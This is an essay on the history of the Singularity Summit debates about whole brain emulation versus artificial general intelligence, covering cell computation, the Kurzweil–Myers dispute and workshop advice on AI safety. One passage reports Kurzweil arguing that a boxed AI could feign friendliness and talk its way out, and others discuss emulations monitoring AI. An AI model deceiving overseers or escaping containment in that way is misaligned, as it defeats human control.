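Sejnowski expected these principles to be at work in radio, radar, cars and power grids within five years, by 2015. He explained most of these applications in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Simon Haykin of McMaster University had proposed a "cognitive radio" in 2005, which would predict which frequencies were about to be free and use them. Cognitive cars would drive better than people because they would share information about the roads. Sensors would report on electricity use, traffic, weather and disease, and something like a central nervous system would use the reports to direct resources.

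Cognitive radio arrived in a much simpler form. American rules from 2010 let devices use empty television channels, but the devices found those channels by looking them up in a database. In a more ambitious scheme, coastal sensors detect naval radar and a central system moves other users off its frequencies. Regulators adopted rules for that scheme in 2015, and commercial service began in 2019. Radar that adapts its own signals was still largely a research subject in 2015. By then, utilities had installed tens of millions of smart meters in the United States, but nothing resembling a nervous system connected them.

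Tesla's cars could steer themselves on motorways in 2015 if the driver kept watch, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. These cars rely mostly on their own sensors, not on communication with other cars. They do use artificial neural networks, which Sejnowski helped develop in the 1980s and whose basic idea comes from the brain. He picked good subjects but was too early on nearly all of them. Only the cars draw much on brain science, and the ideas they use were already decades old when he spoke.

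### How a cell computes

Dennis Bray had spent much of his career studying the machinery inside single cells. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, argued that many proteins mainly process information. Biologists had usually thought of proteins as building materials or as catalysts for chemical reactions. One protein changes the shape or activity of the next, and together they form circuits that amplify, combine and store signals. New Scientist's *Wetware by Dennis Bray* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, compares the proteins to a computer's logic gates. A signal from outside the cell passes from protein to protein until it reaches the ones that make the cell move or change shape.

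The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which Bray modelled for years, shows how this works. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. When the proteins on its surface that bind to food molecules are empty, they activate an enzyme inside the cell, which attaches a phosphate group to a small messenger protein. The messenger drifts to the motors that drive the bacterium's tails and makes the bacterium tumble. When food binds to the surface proteins, the enzyme slows down, fewer messengers reach the motors, and the bacterium keeps swimming straight.

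A second set of enzymes slowly adjusts the surface proteins until the bacterium tumbles at its normal rate again, whatever the amount of food. Because this takes several seconds, the state of the surface proteins records how much food there was a moment ago. The bacterium has no neurons, but it uses this memory to decide what to do, in effect comparing the current food level with the earlier one and swimming on if it has risen.

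If a bacterium can do this, a neuron, which has far more kinds of protein, can presumably do much more. Bray objects on this basis to models that treat neurons as simple switches. In *Brain vs. Machine* (2011), a statement he wrote after the summit, he called it "fatuous" to represent a synapse with a single line of code. This is the best-known version of his objection, but none of the reports of his talk includes it. He wrote that a synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, which it constantly makes and replaces, and that it grows or shrinks as an animal learns. Hormones, blood flow, oxygen and the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also affect it.

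This list shows that a synapse is complicated, but not that a model has to include every detail, which is the question Sandberg raised with his analogy of a gas. Sejnowski's laboratory later found some evidence on that question. In 2015 Tom Bartol, Sejnowski and others measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. When one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another cell, the two shared the same history of activity and were almost exactly the same size. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, and the researchers estimated that synapses have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, so a computer can store the strength of one synapse in about five bits.

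So a short number may be enough to describe a synapse's strength at one moment. Bray's point is more persuasive about learning, because the synapse's proteins determine when its strength will change and by how much. A model that stored only the strength could not learn anything new after the scan.

### The debate with Sejnowski

According to SmartData Collective, the debate came after eight hours of lectures. Bray asked how anyone could model machines on something people don't understand, when so much about even one cell was still unknown. Sejnowski agreed that the complexity was daunting, but replied that computers were improving exponentially, that his group was "taking it one step at a time", and that even incomplete models would "show us what's missing".

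Sejnowski showed a simulation of a synapse releasing its chemical signal. His laboratory's software tracked individual molecules as they drifted, so he evidently did not think a line of code was enough to model a synapse. He also had a good example of an incomplete model being useful. In 2005 he and his colleagues had simulated a chick synapse in this way and compared the results with recordings from real ones. The two matched only if the cell released most of its signal outside the places where textbooks said release happened, a possibility biologists had largely overlooked.

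Sejnowski's article described the same disagreement between two groups of modellers. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, made of very simple neurons. Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain project in Switzerland used neurons with detailed branches and ion channels, called it a "hoax". Sejnowski thought the simple models might be leaving out something essential, while the detailed ones had to include an almost endless list of details, many of them unknown. He wanted the two men to run their models side by side to see what was lost by simplifying. Neither model had senses or a body, and he said the activity in both resembled sleep or epilepsy more than the behaviour of a cat.

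Whole-cell simulation tests the debate more fairly than brain simulation does, because Bray's challenge was about one cell. In 2012, Markus Covert's group at Stanford published the first model of a whole organism to include every gene with a known function. The organism was *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The group wrote 28 separate models, for processes such as copying DNA and building proteins, and had them exchange results after every simulated second. When the researchers disabled genes one at a time, the model's predictions of whether the cell would survive were correct in 79% of cases.

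The errors were useful in the way Sejnowski had said incomplete models would be. In a study the following year, Covert's group compared the growth of real mutant bacteria with the model's predictions. Some of the mismatches suggested that the model had the wrong speeds for particular enzymes, and laboratory measurements confirmed the corrected speeds.

Later work went further with an even simpler cell, a related bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute had stripped of almost all the genes it didn't need to live. By 2025 Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois had simulated its complete life cycle of about 100 minutes in three dimensions, from growth to division, with roughly the right timing and numbers of molecules. But when the Venter Institute first announced a cell of this kind in 2016, its scientists did not know what nearly a third of its genes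 did (149 of 473). It was the simplest cell they could build, so this is a strong point in Bray's favour.

The models also get harder to build as cells get larger. In 2020, Covert's group published a model of *E. coli* that covered 43% of the genes whose functions biologists understood well. A human neuron has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, an elaborate shape and thousands of synapses, and nobody has a comparable model of one. People have learned a lot from models they knew to be incomplete, so Sejnowski was right about method. But Bray was also right about how much work remains. If an emulation needs every neuron modeled at this level of detail, that work has barely begun after sixteen years.

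### Bray's two predictions

Bray was much less sceptical about AI than about copying brains. In *Brain vs. Machine* he separated what a machine can do from how closely its workings resemble a brain's. He expected machines to match people at "any specified intellectual task within a decade", except awareness, which he said no one had any idea how to install. On copying the brain's workings, he wrote that "we are still in the dark ages". He said people lacked the tools to reproduce the brain's constantly changing hardware and did not know how to connect it up. He added that any network would be "just another electric doll" without something equivalent to growing up and learning.

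His decade ended in 2021, when machines were still behind people at many intellectual tasks. They have since caught up at many of these, so his prediction looks a few years early. They did so as he expected, through engineering that only superficially resembles biology. His remark about the electric doll looks less accurate if it applies to all networks. But today's systems get their abilities from long training, which is consistent with his claim that a network needs to learn.

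The essay was for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection that also included a chapter by Koene arguing for whole brain emulation. Koene's plan to measure how each element of a brain behaves is a partial answer to Bray, because a modeller with those measurements can reproduce the behaviour without knowing all the chemistry behind it. But the measurements would have to capture how the behaviour changes with experience, over hours and years as well as milliseconds.

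Bray ended by suggesting that if machines were going to overtake people anyway, modelling every detail of the brain would become "a side issue".

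## How did brain emulation enter the argument about artificial general intelligence?

In New York, Sandberg said that brain emulation puts "a time limit" on AI. An emulated human brain would be a human-level AI, so emulation would produce one if nobody had already built one by other means. According to Bishop's notes, Sandberg thought people could estimate when emulation would work because they already knew a lot about the brain and ways of scanning it. They could also measure their progress in nanometres of resolution or in neurons simulated. Progress toward AGI had no comparable measure in 2009, since nobody knew how many new ideas it would take.

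If the roadmap's estimate is right and emulation is possible before mid-century, some kind of human-level AI would exist by about 2050. But if the brain has no level below which the details average out, emulation may never work, and then it sets no latest date for human-level AI.

### Arel's ten years

Fifty minutes after Sandberg began, Itamar Arel asked the same audience how many expected AGI within ten years. The New Atlantis reported that about a fifth raised their hands and that Arel was surprised to see so few. Jata recorded Arel's conclusion as AGI being "possible within 10 years", a weaker claim than predicting it would happen.

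Arel had built a learning system loosely based on the structure of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It repeated one kind of unit in a hierarchy, and each level searched for regularities in the output of the level below. After training on examples, it could tell smiling faces from frowning ones. Schulman did not see this as a sign that AGI was close, and pointed out that programs had been correcting themselves from examples since the 1960s.

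The criticism of the date was fair, but the paper behind the talk called its method "deep learning", which engineers now use to build the leading AI systems. In Schulman's summary, Arel answered "lots" when asked how many resources society should devote to AGI. That answer was also a better guide to later developments than Schulman thought.

During a coffee break, Gary Marcus complained to Zimmer about a talk in which the speaker promised humanlike AI soon. "Figuring this stuff out in 10 years—I don't believe it," he said. Zimmer doesn't name the speaker, but the description fits Arel. Marcus thought computers were good at sorting things into categories but bad at working out rules from experience, which people do without effort. He was right that ten years was too soon. In 2019, the best language models could write a plausible page of text but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Marcus still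 expected machines to become cleverer than people eventually, perhaps in his grandchildren's time, and he wanted planning to start straight away.

### Learning from brains without copying one

Demis Hassabis proposed a route between Sandberg's and Arel's. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published two days before his San Francisco talk, he said he wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses and was much less interested in how neurons and synapses carry them out. Because a silicon machine has different constraints from a brain, he expected to implement them differently.

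One of Hassabis's examples was how people form concepts from what they perceive. They see streets and buildings and end up with the idea of a city, and they can judge how heavy an object is by looking at it. Hassabis said no good machine-learning method existed for this. He planned to study how the brain does it, using methods from brain imaging to recordings of single cells, and then build the answer into an AGI. By contrast, he thought detailed brain simulations like IBM's or Blue Brain's would take at least 50 years to lead to AGI.

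His example of a brain-inspired program was HMAX, an object-recognition system that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT. Within two years, networks that learned what to look for from over a million labelled photographs had overtaken such systems. Today's models do form concepts such as "city" from pictures and text, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of data, without anyone first discovering how the brain does it.

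Later in 2010 Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had also spoken at that year's summit. McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him saying that the broad arcs of the original plan have gone "unbelievably well". He is more modest about neuroscience, which he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast had supplied "directional clues" in the earlier years. His example was experience replay, in which a program stores its experiences and trains on them again later, much as the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. DeepMind used this in its first well-known system, which learned to play Atari games. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already proposed the technique in 1992, so the brain's example may have encouraged its use more than it inspired the idea.

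Replying to Chalmers at the end of the first day in New York, Kurzweil said nobody was proposing just to emulate a brain and call the result AI, because the engineering would teach people how intelligence works. The New Atlantis asked why copying something at a low level should reveal its higher-level structure. It was a good question, since Sandberg had recommended emulation partly because it required so little understanding. Sporns had a better answer than Kurzweil's when he told Zimmer that researchers can experiment on an emulation to see which arrangements of the network still produce thought.

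### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

By the San Francisco summit, Kurzweil was forecasting that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, by about 2030. Press coverage that week also described his calculation of how complicated the brain's design could be:

1. The human genome has three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
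2. Much of it is repetitive, so a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Sejnowski was reported as agreeing that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, argued that the genome contains molecular tools and the switches that control them, but no design for a brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells react to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, and biologists could discover this only by experiment. Myers predicted that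 in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein's sequence and get back a full description of what the protein does.

Myers had attacked a forecast of one decade. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades and had never proposed building a brain from the genome. He said he meant the calculation only to show that the brain's design is simpler than people think. He added that much of the brain is repetitive, with one module of four neuron types appearing about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

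In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the date had never been his point. He objected that Kurzweil had given no measure of how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning, so nobody could tell from "exponential" growth when the work would finish. On complexity, he compared the genome to a computer chip, whose transistor count doesn't measure how much information it took to write the programs that run on it. He added that neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections, and that the genome doesn't specify those differences.

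*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on SkepticBlog, took a position between the two. It accepted Kurzweil's broad picture of accelerating technology but argued that nobody can reliably apply such a trend to a single scientific problem, because its obstacles and breakthroughs are unpredictable.

Myers had the stronger argument about brains. An adult brain contains a lifetime of learning that was never in the genome, and a short description can still take a very long time to find. Kurzweil's calculation is more useful as a claim about learning machines. A programmer can write the core of a language model in a few hundred lines, but the model's abilities come from billions of numbers learned during training. So a short program can produce a very capable system, though the program need not resemble a brain.

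Myers's prediction about proteins also held, but barely. He had listed protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its sequence, as an unsolved first step. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it in 2020. Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know everything it does, so the full description he asked for is still not possible.

### The workshop after the New York summit

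A smaller group stayed after the 2009 summit for a workshop. In Sandberg's account, the participants disagreed on whether emulation or AGI would come first. They broadly agreed that emulated people were more likely to be friendly to humans than an AI built from scratch, and the meeting's advice was to push emulation forward while continuing to work on friendly AI. The second point matches the informal poll Salamon reported.

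The workshop reflected the institute's concerns more than those of the wider summit audience. When Peter Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most, Bailey estimated that 5% chose robots killing everyone and 30% chose the singularity taking too long.

The speakers had few other ideas for making a nonhuman AI safe. Chalmers suggested running one inside a sealed computing environment and letting it out only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to check, and a much cleverer machine would notice them and talk its way out. It could also pretend to be friendly until it got out.

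Salamon gave three ways emulations could help. The first relies on what people already know about human psychology. The builders could choose whom to copy, and design the copies' institutions and incentives before the technology existed. In her talk on the subject, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman, she added that they could repeatedly start the same person from the same saved state to see how that person behaves in a particular role, which is impossible with a human employee. She noted that moral objections might rule out such tests.

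Her second point was that emulations could monitor a later, less human AI, because they could run fast and in many copies and so keep up with it. If an emulated supervisor ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of nearly three years to examine each day of the AI's activity.

The third advantage is that emulated researchers would have a strong reason to think about theory instead of relying on brute-force experiments. Computers would seem slow to an emulation running at that speed, and a calculation that takes a month would seem to last 83 years. Salamon hoped this focus on theory would lead to AI that its makers understood.

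Speed could also lengthen a lead in an arms race. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. With the same lead in emulation and a thousandfold speed-up, a country could give its researchers four thousand years of thinking time to make AI safe. This would require plenty of spare hardware, since the roadmap's computing estimates were for a single brain running at normal speed. The leading country would also have to spend the time on safety.

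### Fast, copied people

In a mailing-list post titled *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) wrote that most of his group's conclusions still favoured an uploading-driven singularity as "more survivable". He was replying to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had concluded the opposite. Loosemore thought designers could control an AGI's motives, while an unmodified human upload would keep whatever motives the person had. Sandberg answered that only some motives are safe and that an AGI is unlikely to get one of them by chance. Their disagreement is about engineering, because whether an AGI would be safer than an upload of a decent person depends on how well the AGI is designed.

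However, a decent person may not stay decent after being copied a million times. Hanson (1994) worked out the economics in *If Uploads Come First*, fifteen years before the New York summit. Because anyone can copy an upload cheaply, the number of workers grows quickly and wages fall. Total wealth rises, but the uploads who multiply are the ones willing to live hard or short lives.

Salamon's collaborator Shulman (2010) took the argument further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He imagined an employer who saves an emulation at its most alert, copies it for each short task and then deletes the copy. Emulations that object to deletion would lose work to those that don't. Competition would therefore favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

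Shulman illustrated the danger with a nuclear war in which a country could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might accept the trade because it could replace its lost members from saved copies. It could also staff an army or police force with identical loyal copies and reset them before their views changed, which would make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.

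The same stability could help keep the peace. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies that each side trusts, resetting the copies regularly so that they carry no secrets home. Shulman concluded that people should choose and test the first emulations carefully, because their values might spread widely.

All of this depends on who can get copies of the emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that developing emulation openly is safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may be more dangerous if computers are bound to be insecure. They tentatively favoured open research. That seems optimistic, because a thief who copied an emulation could put the emulated person to work, and computer security has not become noticeably easier since 2014.

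### The institute changes its advice

Salamon had raised a more basic problem in her own talk, which was that the better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience needed for emulation also speed up brain-inspired AI. Such an AI could use some of the brain's methods without having a human upbringing or human feelings. It might also be easier to build, because its makers could stop studying the brain once they understood enough to build it. In *Singularity Summit 09*, a blog post responding to Sandberg, Cannell (2009) similarly argued that AGI could come first by using simulations from emulation research.

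Two years after the New York workshop, the institute held another one following the 2011 summit, where the participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes parts of the workshop's report. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. They thought brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation. The deciding factor was that work on emulation would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

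One commenter doubted that brain-inspired AI would be so easy, since researchers could have good artificial neurons and still not know how to connect them. Another replied that the brain is a working example, and that researchers could simulate its simpler parts first.

The commenters also questioned the value of the extra thinking time. Emulated safety researchers would get thousands of years, but so would emulated researchers trying to build AGI without much care. The extra time would help only if the careful group controlled most of the emulations. One commenter argued that whoever controlled them would have no reason to rush, and the other answered that there was "No strong reason but natural stupidity."

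Bostrom reviewed the case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that putting emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one, because emulated researchers would probably then build AGI. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, was not too worried about brain-inspired AI and expected the two technologies to arrive at about the same time anyway.

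### How the race turned out

By late 2026 AI built by other means was far ahead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and METR has found that it doubles in a matter of months. Emulation researchers have yet to produce a validated emulation of a worm.

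The most prominent AI researchers did not overestimate brain emulation, but people who attended AGI conferences, whose outlook was closer to that of the summit's speakers, did. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's book, reports that 46% of respondents at AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI authors did.

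Participants in the 2011 workshop were right that AI would arrive before emulation, but the route they feared played little part. Today's systems are neural networks, an idea that came from the brain decades before the summits. Their rapid progress has come from more data, more computing power and better training methods, and almost nothing has come from brain scans or wiring maps. Cannell also argued that uploads might still win because they would arrive already educated, while an AGI would need something like decades of experience in a real or virtual body. That argument has held up less well, because language models learn from text in months.

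The hope that emulation could make AI safer persisted after AI's prospects changed. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised a workshop at which Koene interviewed Sandberg and two others about it. In May 2023 Sandberg chaired another meeting in Oxford with Allison Duettmann, of the nonprofit Foresight Institute. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) argues that software based directly on human brains could be intelligent and share human values.

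Emulation is now much less likely to arrive in time to help. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of around 2125 for a human emulation, and Bostrom's condition that the two technologies should be close together no longer holds. But the objection that finally turned the institute against emulation, that brain research would speed up AI, is also much weaker now. AI is advancing so quickly without help from neuroscience that mapping more brains would probably not speed it up by much.

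Salamon mentioned that a limited AI, kept partly under control, could do the scientific work needed for emulation, and the emulated people could then take charge of building anything more powerful. This order of events is still possible, and AI already does a small part of the scientific work by tracing neurons in brain images. But the plan would succeed only if the companies and governments with the most capable AI delayed building the next generation until the emulations were ready.
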